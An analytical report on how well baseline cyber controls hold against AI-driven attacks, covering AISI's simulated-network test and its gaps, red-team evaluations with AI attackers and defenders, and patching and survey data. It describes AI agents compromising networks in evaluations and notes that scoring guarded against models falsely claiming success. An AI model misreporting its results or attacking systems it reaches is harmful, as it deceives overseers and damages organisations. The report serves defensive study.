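Thesis9 reports that OpenAI tightened its safeguards before launch and vets people who want broader access for security work. These safeguards matter a great deal for judging what criminals can do today, but less for the conditional claim, which is about whether an organisation's own controls hold up against better AI. A firm protected only by these safeguards could lose that protection if someone gets around them or builds an equally capable model without them.

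The missing patches are a more serious problem for the test. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November on systems that lacked every fix issued since the end of August. Microsoft releases security fixes monthly, so a company this far behind would almost certainly have broken the 14-day rule in Cyber Essentials. If the models' attack relied on a flaw that Microsoft fixed in September or October, a fully patched network would have blocked it.

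That would be only partly reassuring, because a model with no internet access could not read about the new fixes during the test and may have had to find such a flaw by itself. A model that can do this has a good chance of finding others that nobody has fixed. AISI could settle part of the question by installing the later patches and rerunning the same models.

The effect of turning off Windows protections is harder to judge. AISI disabled a group of features that didn't work well on the simulated machines, including Credential Guard, which isolates stored login secrets from the rest of the operating system. The models had to recover an administrator's password in scrambled form, so disabling Credential Guard could have removed an important obstacle. It could also have made no difference, if the models didn't need the secrets that Credential Guard protects.

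The router mistake let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected systems, including the servers that manage accounts, without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They could therefore bypass outer defences such as closing exposed services, the control with the best evidence behind it. AISI compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. Real attackers often get one, for instance by tricking an employee, so the test is still relevant, but mainly to what happens after the first break-in.

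Specialists spent months securing Zero Energy, yet one faulty setting exposed its most important servers. Few organisations give so small a network that much expert attention. The conditional claim covers only organisations that apply the controls fully, and this mistake suggests that fewer organisations do so than think they do.

Thesis9 reports AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do. This is a reasonable judgement about the models, because more computing power, better supporting software or a human operator could all improve their performance. But their success rate against real companies could still be lower than on Zero Energy, since a real company may have protections that the range lacked.

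### Why the missing response team matters most

The lack of a security team limits what the test can show about the conditional claim more than any other gap. Baseline controls include monitoring as well as barriers, and monitoring is useful only if someone acts on it. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its devices, but nobody, human or AI, investigated suspicious activity, changed stolen passwords or disconnected machines. The models could therefore make any number of noisy mistakes without a defender responding.

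The longer an attack takes, the more chances defenders have to stop it. Suppose a security team has a 10 per cent chance, a number invented for illustration, of spotting an intruder and shutting it out in each hour. An attack as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run would then have about a 1 per cent chance of finishing before the team stopped it. The chance would be about 20 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run and 57 per cent for its fastest. A real team's chances would vary with what the attacker was doing, but the example shows how quickly the same team becomes less effective as attacks get faster.

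Monitoring only during office hours would help much less, because a 15.4-hour attack that begins at 6 p.m. on a Friday is over before 9:30 a.m. on Saturday.

The models' ability to evade detection is also uncertain. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports that the model scored 52 per cent on short challenges in evading detection, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, it scored 100 per cent, up from Sol's 85. If short challenges are a fair guide, models are improving faster at breaking in than at hiding, which makes monitoring more valuable.

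However, Cyber Essentials does not require such a team, and many organisations do not have one. Zero Energy is therefore more realistic for those organisations.

### Ranges with active defenders

A few researchers have added defenders to their simulated networks. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker against several networks, first without defenders and then with AI defenders that tightened the networks' settings, watched for intruders and responded to them. Without defenders, the attacker achieved 41 to 100 per cent of its possible successes, depending on the network. In the scenarios where the researchers added defenders, it achieved 0 to 55 per cent.

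The best defensive strategy stopped the attacker from capturing any targets on two networks, one with six machines and one with 30, where it had previously captured them all. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines when unopposed and none against a defender. The defence was less effective on a simulated business network, where the attacker took three times as long but still got into just over half as many machines as before.

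A cheaper defender did badly on that business network. The researchers replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with a smaller model that can run on a company's own computers. It noticed the attacker ten times faster than Opus had and removed malicious software, but it locked itself out and never changed the stolen passwords, so the attacker could still use them. Despite the faster detection, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

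RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made in breaking into a system. An organisation that only partly cleans up after an intrusion may therefore make the next one cheaper. RAND also recommends that evaluators include active defenders in their tests.

The results with defenders support the conditional claim, but they come from an easier contest than the one Zero Energy raises. The strongest defender in the April 2026 study was Claude Opus 4.6, a model that completed half of The Last Ones on average. GPT-6.2 Astra is far more capable, though defenders could use better models too. The defenders also repaired weak settings, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from responding to attacks. Sessions on some networks lasted only an hour, whereas a real security team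 has to stay alert for months.

Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics or for CYBER RANGES, which sells simulated networks, and they presented the smaller model as suitable for customers. They therefore have a commercial reason to find that AI defenders work. But they reported the smaller model's failure in detail, which makes their other results somewhat easier to trust.

### Other tests against defended networks

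*Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test that the American consulting firm Booz Allen published in September. The firm had nine American and nine Chinese models attack a live, defended corporate network. Each model had its own machine and issued commands one at a time, without the supporting software that attackers normally build around a model. Booz Allen scored the models on what network logs and intrusion sensors recorded, so a model got no credit for falsely claiming success.

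Only Claude Mythos completed the intrusion, both with an employee's stolen login and from outside the network without one. With the login, it gained administrator control on every attempt. The attack from outside partly makes up for the router mistake in Zero Energy, because here the model had to get through the outer defences. But the intrusion sensors only recorded the attack for scoring, and there was no security team to stop it.

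Booz Allen then gave supporting software to a model that had ranked 15th, and the model matched Claude Mythos. A ranking of models tested without such software is therefore a poor guide to which attackers are dangerous. The result also makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy less reassuring, because AISI did not try every way of supporting the model. The cheap models that criminals already use inside attack frameworks may be more capable than they appear in unaided tests.

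By contrast, Irregular evaluated GPT-6 Astra and found that it could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI saw the same model defeat Zero Energy in every completed run.

These findings can both be correct. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, and Zero Energy had old patches, disabled Windows protections and a misconfigured router. Irregular's targets may have had none of these problems. The two evaluators may also have given the model different amounts of time; the median run on Zero Energy took nearly two days. The disagreement is a good reason not to treat the Zero Energy result as conclusive for hardened networks in general.

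The models that reached real systems during evaluations in 2026 mostly used basic means, so those cases are poor tests of the conditional claim.

### What the result means for real organisations

The NCSC published its response, by Peter Haigh, on the same day as AISI's results. Constantin reports that the agency told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. The advice was for all organisations, including those with good security. NCSC staff had given a more reassuring assessment a week earlier. The two are compatible, because the earlier assessment was about attacks that had already happened, mostly with cheaper models, while Haigh was responding to what the best models can now do.

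The result is stronger evidence of risk to organisations whose defences are weaker than Zero Energy's, including many that meet official standards, than to hardened organisations in general. A company can pass Cyber Essentials without a dedicated computer for its administrators or encrypted traffic inside its network. Zero Energy had both, and the models still took control. A certified company would have newer patches than Zero Energy, which might or might not have stopped the models. In an open letter to business leaders, the UK government says large organisations should use the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, which is more demanding than Cyber Essentials.

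There is much less evidence about organisations with current patches, few exposed services and a team that responds at any hour. The tests with active defenders suggest that such an organisation would stop many attacks, but they used weaker attackers. AISI plans to test a new version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. Comparing the results should show how much the outer defences contribute.

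Attackers could profit even if few of their attempts succeeded. Suppose a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards, could break into 2 per cent of well-defended companies, and each attempt cost $168 whether or not it worked. The attacker would spend about $8,400 per successful break-in. The criminal who used Claude Code for extortion in 2025 demanded at least $75,000 from each victim. A single attempt would pose little risk to any one company, but attackers could afford to keep trying at that price.

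## Can organisations patch faster than AI finds and exploits flaws?

The machines in Zero Energy lacked every fix issued since the end of August, so the test did not show how much prompt patching would have helped. Patching works only against flaws that the software's maker has already fixed, and only if the organisation installs the fix before an attack. An organisation that patches within a month still installs the fix in time for most of the flaws that attackers go on to exploit. But the typical organisation takes longer, and attackers exploit nearly a quarter of these flaws on or before the day they become public.

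### The life of a vulnerability

A flaw can sit in a program for years before anyone notices it. The person who finds it may work for the program's maker, a research team or a criminal group. Researchers normally report a flaw privately and keep it secret for an agreed period while the maker writes and tests a fix. The maker then releases the patch, and at about the same time the flaw receives a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue of known flaws. Every organisation that uses the software still has to learn about the patch, test it and install it on each machine.

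AI can speed up all of these stages, but it doesn't help attackers and defenders equally at each one.

| Stage | Help for attackers | Help for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Finds flaws to use as zero-days | Finds flaws for the maker to fix first |
| Repair | None, but a slow repair gives them more time | Checks reports and drafts fixes, which people still review |
| Between patch and exploit | Works out the flaw from the patch and helps write an exploit | Helps decide which patches are urgent |
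| Installation | Finds machines that still lack the patch | Can automate the work, at the risk of breaking a live system |

The third stage exists because a patch reveals the flaw it fixes. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, see which lines changed and work out what the old code did wrong. If the new version checks the length of a file name, for example, the old one probably mishandles very long names. This comparison used to require a skilled analyst, but a language model can now do much of it quickly. Software makers can't prevent it by publishing fewer details, because customers need the new code and attackers can be customers too. In June, CISA (2026) issued new patching rules for federal agencies and warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw.

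According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, at least two groups exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before Microsoft released fixes in late July 2025. Three more groups exploited it afterwards. They may have learned of the flaw from the patch or from news of the earlier attacks. Either way, prompt patching could have stopped these later groups, but not the earlier ones.

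### How soon attackers exploit new flaws

The best recent figures come from VulnCheck, a company that collects evidence of exploitation. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws for which such evidence first appeared in the first half of 2026.

| First known exploitation | Number of flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 75 | 15% |
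| 32 days to a year after | 156 | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years after | 56 | 11% |
| 2 to 4 years after | 37 | 7% |
| More than 4 years after | 55 | 11% |

If a patch is available the day a flaw is published, a firm that always installs it 31 days later would have fixed 304 of the 495 flaws (61 per cent) before attackers first used them. Installing every patch the same day would have fixed at most another 75 in time (15 percentage points). The other 116 could not have been patched before attackers first used them.

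This calculation understates the value of patching quickly, because VulnCheck records only the date of each flaw's first known exploitation. Most victims of a zero-day may be attacked later, as with SharePoint, when more groups have the exploit. But evidence of an attack often takes a long time to surface, so some flaws in the lower rows probably belong in higher ones.

Attackers seem to be getting faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. However, the share of flaws exploited by the day of publication has no clear trend. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) puts it at 23.6 per cent for 2024 and about 29 per cent for 2025, so the 2026 figure has returned to the 2024 level.

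*M-Trends 2026*, a report from Google's incident response business Mandiant, estimates that flaws in 2025 were exploited a mean of seven days before the patch, compared with 63 days after it in 2018 (Kutscher, 2026). Kutscher concludes that exploitation before a patch is now routine, but a mean can't establish that. If attackers exploited nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the mean would be seven days before the patch, even though a firm that patched within a week would have been safe from nine of the ten. VulnCheck's much less alarming figure doesn't contradict Mandiant's, because VulnCheck also counts from publication, includes flaws that are many years old and reports a median.

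Mandiant found that 32 per cent of the intrusions it investigated in 2025 began with an exploit, and Verizon reported a similar share, 31 per cent of breaches. AI accounts for little of either figure. Help Net Security notes that Verizon's data predates the surge in AI-aided vulnerability research, and Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches. Organisations were already patching too slowly to keep up with attackers who worked mostly without AI.

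### How long organisations take to patch

Insurers have found that firms that patch faster make fewer claims, but the average firm is getting slower. Verizon's 2026 report put the median time to fully patch a flaw at 43 days, up from 32. CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The 13,000 organisations in Verizon's data had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on that list, down from 38 per cent a year earlier.

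The security company Qualys supplied more than a billion patching records for Verizon's analysis. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, counts "instances", each of which is one flaw on one machine. The median instance took nine days to fix after a scan detected it, the same as before. Verizon's figure of 43 days is longer, probably because it measures the time until a flaw is gone from the whole organisation. A firm may patch half its machines in nine days but need another month to reach the last one, and attackers will look for whichever machine is still unpatched.

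Qualys attributes the slowdown to the growing number of flaws to fix. Its customers had 68.7 million instances of flaws on CISA's list in the first of four yearly reports and 527.3 million in the latest. In the first year, 31 million of them (45 per cent) were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw. By 2025 organisations had improved on that share, to 35 per cent, but the larger total meant that 184 million instances were still open. Some of the growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines, which would make the burden on each firm look heavier than it is.

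Verizon suggests that organisations may have reached a "speed of light" for patching, the fastest any process can go when people must assess each flaw, wait for a maintenance slot and approve the change. Abbasi argues that only automatic repair can be faster. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, sells automatic repair, but the argument is reasonable. Phones and web browsers already update themselves, and their owners have almost no backlog. Company servers are harder to update automatically because other software depends on them.

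### Why patching everything was never the aim

Woods and Seymour estimate that attackers exploit about 5 per cent of known vulnerabilities. A firm that knew which ones attackers would exploit could fix those at once and leave the rest for routine maintenance. Lists of known exploited flaws, such as CISA's, are an attempt to approximate that knowledge.

CISA's June directive requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer the rest. An agency must consider whether the machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the exploit, and how much control the exploit would give them. Automox, which sells patching software, writes that the shortest deadline is now three days, compared with about two weeks under the old rules. In some cases agencies must also check whether an intruder got in before they applied the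 patch, since patching doesn't remove an intruder.

More recent percentages are lower still. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) quotes a VulnCheck researcher's count of 100,000 flaws published in 2026 by mid-November. Attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or 1.4 per cent. VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws fell from 2.7 per cent in late 2023 to 1.4 per cent in the first half of 2026. Neither figure can be compared directly with the 5 per cent, because attackers haven't yet had years to use the newest flaws.

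Defenders also had more exploited flaws to fix, even though the ratio of exploited to published flaws fell. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10 per cent on the previous six months, while the number of newly published ones rose by 45 per cent.

The lists have gaps too. CISA's list had 82 exploited flaws for the first half of 2026, against 239 in Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* and 495 in VulnCheck's list. VulnCheck also saw attacks on 61 flaws in vulnerable machines it runs as decoys, and CISA had listed only 12 of them. A flaw joins any of these lists only after someone has exploited it, so the first victims get no warning.

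### Will most flaws remain unused?

Attackers have ignored most flaws because exploiting them wasn't worth the trouble. Suppose a flaw affects a program that only 20 reachable firms use, and an attacker expects to make an average of $500 from each after allowing for failures, or $10,000 in total. Nobody would pay a specialist $15,000 to write the exploit and run the attacks, but somebody probably would attack if an AI agent could do the same work for $200.

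Cheap automation should therefore increase the number of flaws that attackers use, though some evidence suggests that the increase will have limits. Flashpoint reports that 19 per cent of the flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026 already had public or working exploit code, far more than attackers were seen to use. The effort of writing an exploit was evidently not the only obstacle. Many flaws give an attacker little access, affect software that few organisations expose, or offer a harder way into a network than one already available.

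Agents also reduce the other work an attack requires, such as finding victims and adapting an exploit to each one. Johnson describes AI-aided attackers trying to exploit all of a target's internet-facing systems in quick succession. An attacker who works like this has no reason to choose only the most convenient flaws.

The percentage of known flaws that attackers exploit will probably stay low, partly because AI keeps adding newly discovered flaws to the total. Defenders have more reason to worry about the number of exploited flaws, and about whether past attacks remain a good guide to future ones. A list of flaws that human attackers have exploited will be less useful if AI agents exploit different ones. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reports that newly exploited flaws rose by up to 40 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. That figure needs caution, because the headline of the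 company's announcement describes the same change as a jump "from 8% to 40%".

### What AI discovery has done so far

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a coordinated effort to find and fix flaws before attackers had models that could find them. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were at first withheld from the public but available to software makers, who used them to fix their products. This arrangement is meant to give defenders a lead at the discovery stage, the only stage at which a maker can act before the flaw is public.

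In May, Anthropic reported 23,019 findings. By mid-year, VulnCheck could match only 126 of them to published CVEs and found evidence that attackers had exploited only one. It also complains that Anthropic's public ledger stayed at its original 1,611 entries, although more than 150 had passed the disclosure deadline in Anthropic's own policy. VulnCheck concludes that AI discovery has been overhyped relative to the evidence.

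The criticism of the ledger is fair, but delays in confirming and fixing flaws could also plausibly explain the low number of CVEs. Someone has to confirm each reported flaw, and the software's maker then has to write a fix. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes reports arriving faster than programmers can deal with them. The backlog led cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, and a bug-reporting scheme on the HackerOne platform to stop accepting reports. If repair is the bottleneck, a small number of published flaws is weak evidence of how many real ones the models found.

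Large software makers have fixed flaws in record numbers. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to Qualys figures in The Straits Times. Martin quotes Richard Horne of the NCSC as saying that more than a thousand flaws were patched in a single month in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers.

Exploitation did not rise as fast as patching, at least at first. Martin wrote in late September that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the rise in patches, and officials still saw no matching increase in exploitation at the start of November. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, roughly as many as in earlier periods. VulnCheck could attribute 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had exploited 14 of these, or 1.3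 per cent, about the same share as for flaws in general. The NCSC later reported a marked rise in AI-aided attacks, but these exploited known weaknesses rather than new flaws.

At least three things could explain why no rise in exploitation has been seen yet. Makers may have found and fixed the flaws first, which was Glasswing's aim. Attackers may have been slow to adopt the tools, in which case the rise is still to come. Or they may have exploited some of these flaws without anyone noticing yet. The NCSC's warnings are based on the second explanation. The first is probably also true, because attackers can't use a fixed flaw against organisations that install the patch.

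Organisations that don't install a patch are worse off than if nobody had found the flaw, because the patch reveals where the flaw is. Finding flaws in large numbers therefore helps organisations that patch quickly and harms those that patch slowly. Johnson reports that Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at America's National Security Agency (NSA), compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush that feeds such fires. Software could well be safer afterwards, but that wouldn't undo the harm to organisations attacked in the meantime.

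### When the patch causes the outage

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, American organisations had a series of failures. *AI: ‘Vulnageddon’ Arrives* (Parekh, 2026) lists Microsoft's email, air traffic control, the payroll company Workday, Chase bank, United Airlines, an internal network at the NSA and several Apple services. All the organisations denied that a hack was the cause.

In a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, experts and US officials said that hurried patching was probably a major factor in the US outages, though the causes remained unclear. Banking executives said they were rushing to deal with recent patches after an outage of their own. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes reports that the banks and the NSA tied the failures to fixes for flaws that AI had found. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, saw no indication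 that the outages were related, but patching could still have been a common factor, since many organisations were installing large numbers of urgent fixes at the same time.

Emergency patches are often installed without full testing, and they change components that much other software relies on. In September, Dave Chismon of the NCSC pointed out that a failed attack does the attacker little harm, while a bad patch that takes down a company's remote access can cause the very disruption the defender wanted to avoid. He thinks a person therefore has to weigh each defensive action, a delay that attackers don't face.

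A calculation with invented figures shows when testing a patch is worth the delay. Suppose five days of tests reduce the chance that the patch breaks a system from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, an outage costs £100,000 and a break-in costs £2 million. Skipping the tests then adds £900 to the expected cost of outages (0.9 per cent of £100,000). This saves money overall only if the chance of a break-in through the flaw during those five days is above 0.045 per cent (£900 ÷ £2 million). The chance is surely higher for a remote-access gateway with a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, and almost certainly lower for a printer server that nobody outside the building can reach. Applying the same rule to both would therefore cause either needless outages or needless break-ins.

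### Is patching within hours still basic?

KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC advised organisations in December to start with their internet-connected systems, disconnect any that don't need to be online, and patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)". The agency also advised them to take offline or replace systems they can't scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that an intruder may already be inside.

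The NCSC acknowledges that none of this is new. Patching within hours is basic in the sense that everyone knows it is sensible, but not in the sense that an ordinary organisation can do it. The median organisation in Verizon's data took 43 days to patch. If an IT team works 40 hours a week, an urgent patch released at a random time has about a three-in-four chance of arriving when nobody is at work. To install it within hours, the organisation needs either staff on call, with a way to reverse a bad update, or systems that update themselves.

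Small organisations can comply more cheaply by owning fewer things that need urgent patches. A firm that moves its email and files to a large cloud provider hands most of the patching to engineers who are on duty all night. If its only remaining exposed device updates automatically, the firm may meet the NCSC's target without hiring anyone. A hospital with 30 specialised systems from different suppliers can't do the same.

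The change in advice also affects the conditional claim, because it makes the controls harder to apply fully. The claim looks weak under a 14-day patching rule if attackers can turn a patch into an exploit in a day. A rule measured in hours makes the claim easier to defend, but it would then cover far fewer organisations.

### Controls that work against an unknown flaw

Patching does not protect an organisation against a zero-day, however fast it is done. Scanners that search for known flaws don't help either, and anti-malware software that recognises known malicious code may miss whatever the attacker installs. MFA helps if the attacker still has to log in, but some flaws let an attacker bypass the login page.

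Keeping systems unreachable from the public internet remains the most dependable defence, but that isn't an option for services that outsiders have to reach, such as the MOVEit servers that Clop attacked.

For services that have to stay online, organisations aim to limit what an intruder gains from one break-in. Segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts the traffic between them, so an intruder on a web server can't connect directly to the payroll database. Limits on accounts serve the same purpose. They matter more than the attention given to zero-days suggests, because attackers who are already inside rarely need another software flaw. According to the Center for Internet Security, Verizon found that 83 per cent of privilege escalation incidents, in which an intruder gains more powerful rights, did not involve exploiting a vulnerability. The intruders could rely on misconfigured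 systems, stolen credentials and accounts with too many permissions. Segmentation can also fail, as when OpenAI's models reached Zero Energy's research division even though its divisions had separate account systems.

Monitoring can reveal what an attacker does after using an unknown flaw, even when nobody recognises the exploit. But it is weakest on the devices where attackers most often use such flaws. Kutscher explains that spies favour VPN gateways and routers, which usually can't run the security software that watches ordinary computers. Intruders using the malicious program BRICKSTORM remained in networks for nearly 400 days, so a firm that keeps its logs for 90 days could not find out how they had got in. Forwarding these devices' logs to separate storage and keeping them longer is a cheap improvement.

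New Zealand's NCSC concludes that organisations should assume attackers will compromise them, and should prepare by layering their defences, watching for unusual behaviour and planning their response. This is sound advice, but it means organisations can no longer count on their controls to keep attackers out, and their safety depends on how quickly they notice and react.

### Weaknesses in the cryptography itself

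On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Ordinary patches cannot fix these weaknesses. The companies had reported them to the US government and are withholding their methods.

Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them by relying on mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve without the right key. Most security flaws in cryptography are programming mistakes, which a maker can fix in its own product. These weaknesses, however, are in the mathematics, so even a program with no mistakes can be vulnerable, and the remedy is to replace the affected methods. The companies recommend post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. It relies on different mathematics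 and does not share the weaknesses.

It is hard for outsiders to judge how serious the danger is. The companies say the findings aren't an immediate threat to the public, but they don't name any algorithm. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the US government published two different assessments on 2 December. Three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice, the NSA described the discoveries as a serious danger to the encryption that guards sensitive data. Both assessments could be true if an attack would be difficult today but the data has to stay secret for many years.

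Secrecy gives defenders some time. A software patch shows attackers which lines of code to examine, whereas this announcement reveals only that weaknesses exist somewhere in widely used cryptography. That is still a useful hint to other researchers, and the companies note that laboratories outside the United States are also working on AI.

Migration is much slower than patching, because both ends of a connection have to support the new method before either can rely on it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish several years from now, but are now aiming for the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Most organisations will get the new standards through updates to their browsers, operating systems and cloud services, so those that patch promptly will have less left to do. They will still have to find the old devices and custom programs that no supplier will update. Migration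 also cannot protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored. If one of the weaknesses lets an attacker decrypt them, the attacker can do so without touching the organisation's network, where monitoring might have detected the activity.

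## How much harm remains when many organisations lack the basics?

Patching protects only the organisations that do it, and just 34 per cent of British businesses have a policy of installing security updates within 14 days. Only 24 per cent report having controls in all five areas of Cyber Essentials. The aggregate claim is that baseline controls, even applied this unevenly, keep total harm from AI misuse low. Most weakly protected organisations did escape serious harm in the past, but largely because attacking them was unprofitable, and AI is making such attacks profitable.

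### Who has the basics

The British figures come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The research company Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities for DSIT between August and December 2025.

| Control or measure | All businesses | Medium | Large | Charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas | 24% | 51% | 70% | 13% |
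| Policy of installing security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% | 20% |
| Any requirement for two-factor authentication | 47% | 79% | 90% | 38% |
| Backups of any kind | 88% | 95% | 90% | 72% |
| Security monitoring tools or monitoring of users | 48% | 80% | 91% | 36% |
| Checks on risks from suppliers | 16% | 31% | 51% | 10% |

Patching is the most common gap. Of the businesses that fall short in at least one of the five areas, nearly nine in ten have no policy of patching within 14 days. Among large firms, 73 per cent have this policy and 70 per cent cover all five areas, so large firms with the policy usually cover the other four areas too.

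The 24 per cent figure counts a corner shop and a bank equally, and most British businesses have fewer than ten employees. The figure would be higher if DSIT weighted firms by their number of staff or customers. Even so, DSIT's estimates imply that nearly 1.1 million of about 1.4 million businesses lack at least one of the five areas.

Progress is slow and uneven. The share of the smallest businesses that require two-factor authentication rose from 35 to 43 per cent in a year. But the share of all businesses with controls in all five areas is lower now than in 2020/21, when it was 29 per cent. Among businesses with 10 to 49 employees, the share with a continuity plan that covers cyber security fell from 53 to 44 per cent in a year.

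Firms that buy cyber insurance through the broker Marsh are far better protected. Risk & Insurance reports that the share using endpoint detection and response rose from 82 per cent in 2023 to 91 per cent in 2025. The share with a target time for patching critical flaws rose from 53 to 89 per cent. Some of the second increase may come from a change in the question, because Marsh's 2023 analysis counted only firms that aimed to patch within seven days. Insurers also ask for these controls before they offer cover, so Marsh's clients don't represent businesses in general. Only 10 per cent of the businesses in DSIT's survey had a dedicated cyber insurance policy.

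### Controls on paper and controls in force

Organisations reported both sets of figures themselves, and some respondents didn't know the answers. DSIT surveyed whoever had most responsibility for cyber security, yet 18 per cent of businesses could not say whether they followed Cyber Essentials or a similar standard. In the smallest businesses, only 3 per cent of respondents worked in IT.

Even accurate answers can make firms seem much better protected than they are. A firm with a patching target may not meet it, and the median organisation in Verizon's data still took 43 days to remove a flaw completely. Likewise, a firm can truthfully report that it uses endpoint detection when the software runs on only some of its machines. If 91 per cent of firms have the software and it runs on an average of 80 per cent of their computers (the 80 per cent is invented for illustration), only 73 per cent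 of all the computers have it. Attackers can search for the rest, as users of the Artex attack framework did when they listed the Windows machines without one company's security software.

Monitoring has a similar gap. Risk & Insurance reports that, in Marsh's 2025 data, firms with round-the-clock security teams had better outcomes than firms with basic monitoring. The survey answers in the table above don't distinguish between the two, because a firm with a single monitoring tool that nobody checks at night still counts as a yes. True coverage is therefore probably lower than the table suggests.

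### Why the gaps persist

Richard Horne of the NCSC blames decades of underinvestment. At the launch of the agency's annual review, he said, "For decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap" (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). Woollacott reports that operators of critical infrastructure need to invest much more.

Horne's phrase "got away with" is accurate, because saving money on security has cost most firms little so far. Among businesses that had suffered a breach or attack, DSIT found that the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and 95 per cent put the cost at £4,000 or less. About 3 per cent of businesses suffered a cybercrime other than phishing during the year, and nine in ten of those that lost money put the cost at £7,500 or less. An owner who assumed a 3 per cent chance each year of losing £7,500 would expect to lose an average of £225 a year, which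 buys very little of an IT specialist's time.

Herley (2009), a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that it was rational for individual computer users to ignore most security advice, because the effort of following it would outweigh the harm from the attacks. The reasoning extends to small firms, but its serious weakness is that it can overlook the rare, very expensive incidents that can close a business. DSIT warns that such incidents are hard to measure with a survey of this size, and an owner who judges the risk by what happened to other local firms will miss them too.

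Low awareness of government support adds to the problem. Only 17 per cent of businesses had heard of Cyber Essentials, and when DSIT asked where they sought advice, 1 per cent named the NCSC. It is more common to pay another company to handle some security, as about 44 per cent of the smallest businesses and 70 per cent of medium-sized ones do. This is often the only way a firm without its own IT staff can afford overnight monitoring.

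Old equipment may also prevent a willing organisation from adopting the basics. A large manufacturer told DSIT's researchers that its machines rely on old software that would not meet the Cyber Essentials rules. A factory machine can outlast the software that runs it by many years, and replacing a working production line to get a security patch is hard to justify. The scheme lets firms cut such software off from the internet instead, but they may then lose remote maintenance or live production data. One manufacturer's account can't establish how common this problem is. But industrial operators share it, so it will matter more if AI-powered attacks reach critical infrastructure within two years, as the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns.

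The remaining reason is that much of the damage falls on other people. Suppose a payroll company could spend £20,000 a year on better monitoring, which would cut its own expected losses by £8,000 and its customers' by £50,000. The spending would save £38,000 overall but leave the company £12,000 worse off, so it has a financial reason not to spend the money. Similarly, pharmacies and medical practices bore much of the very large cost of Change Healthcare's missing second factor.

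Customers could correct this by demanding better security, but few do. DSIT found that 3 per cent of businesses require their suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials. Among large firms, 26 per cent now require it, up from 10 per cent a year earlier. One medium-sized retailer or wholesaler bought a customer database that didn't support multi-factor authentication, even though the person responsible for security had raised the problem. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) argues that people often underestimate how much their own security depends on what others do, which makes their spending less effective. A firm makes this mistake if it secures its own network but never asks about its payroll supplier's security.

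### Why most weak targets used to escape

Over a million British businesses lack some of the basics, yet surprisingly few suffered serious harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) examines the same puzzle among internet users. Most people at the time reused passwords and ignored updates, but estimates suggest that fewer than 5 per cent had an account hijacked each year.

Their explanation is that criminals attack in bulk and need to make money on average. In simplified form, the attacker's expected profit is:

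profit = chance that nobody else stops the fraud × sum over all targets of (chance of success × gain) − total cost of the attack

"Nobody else" here means a third party such as a bank, which may cancel a fraudulent transfer even after the criminal has the password.

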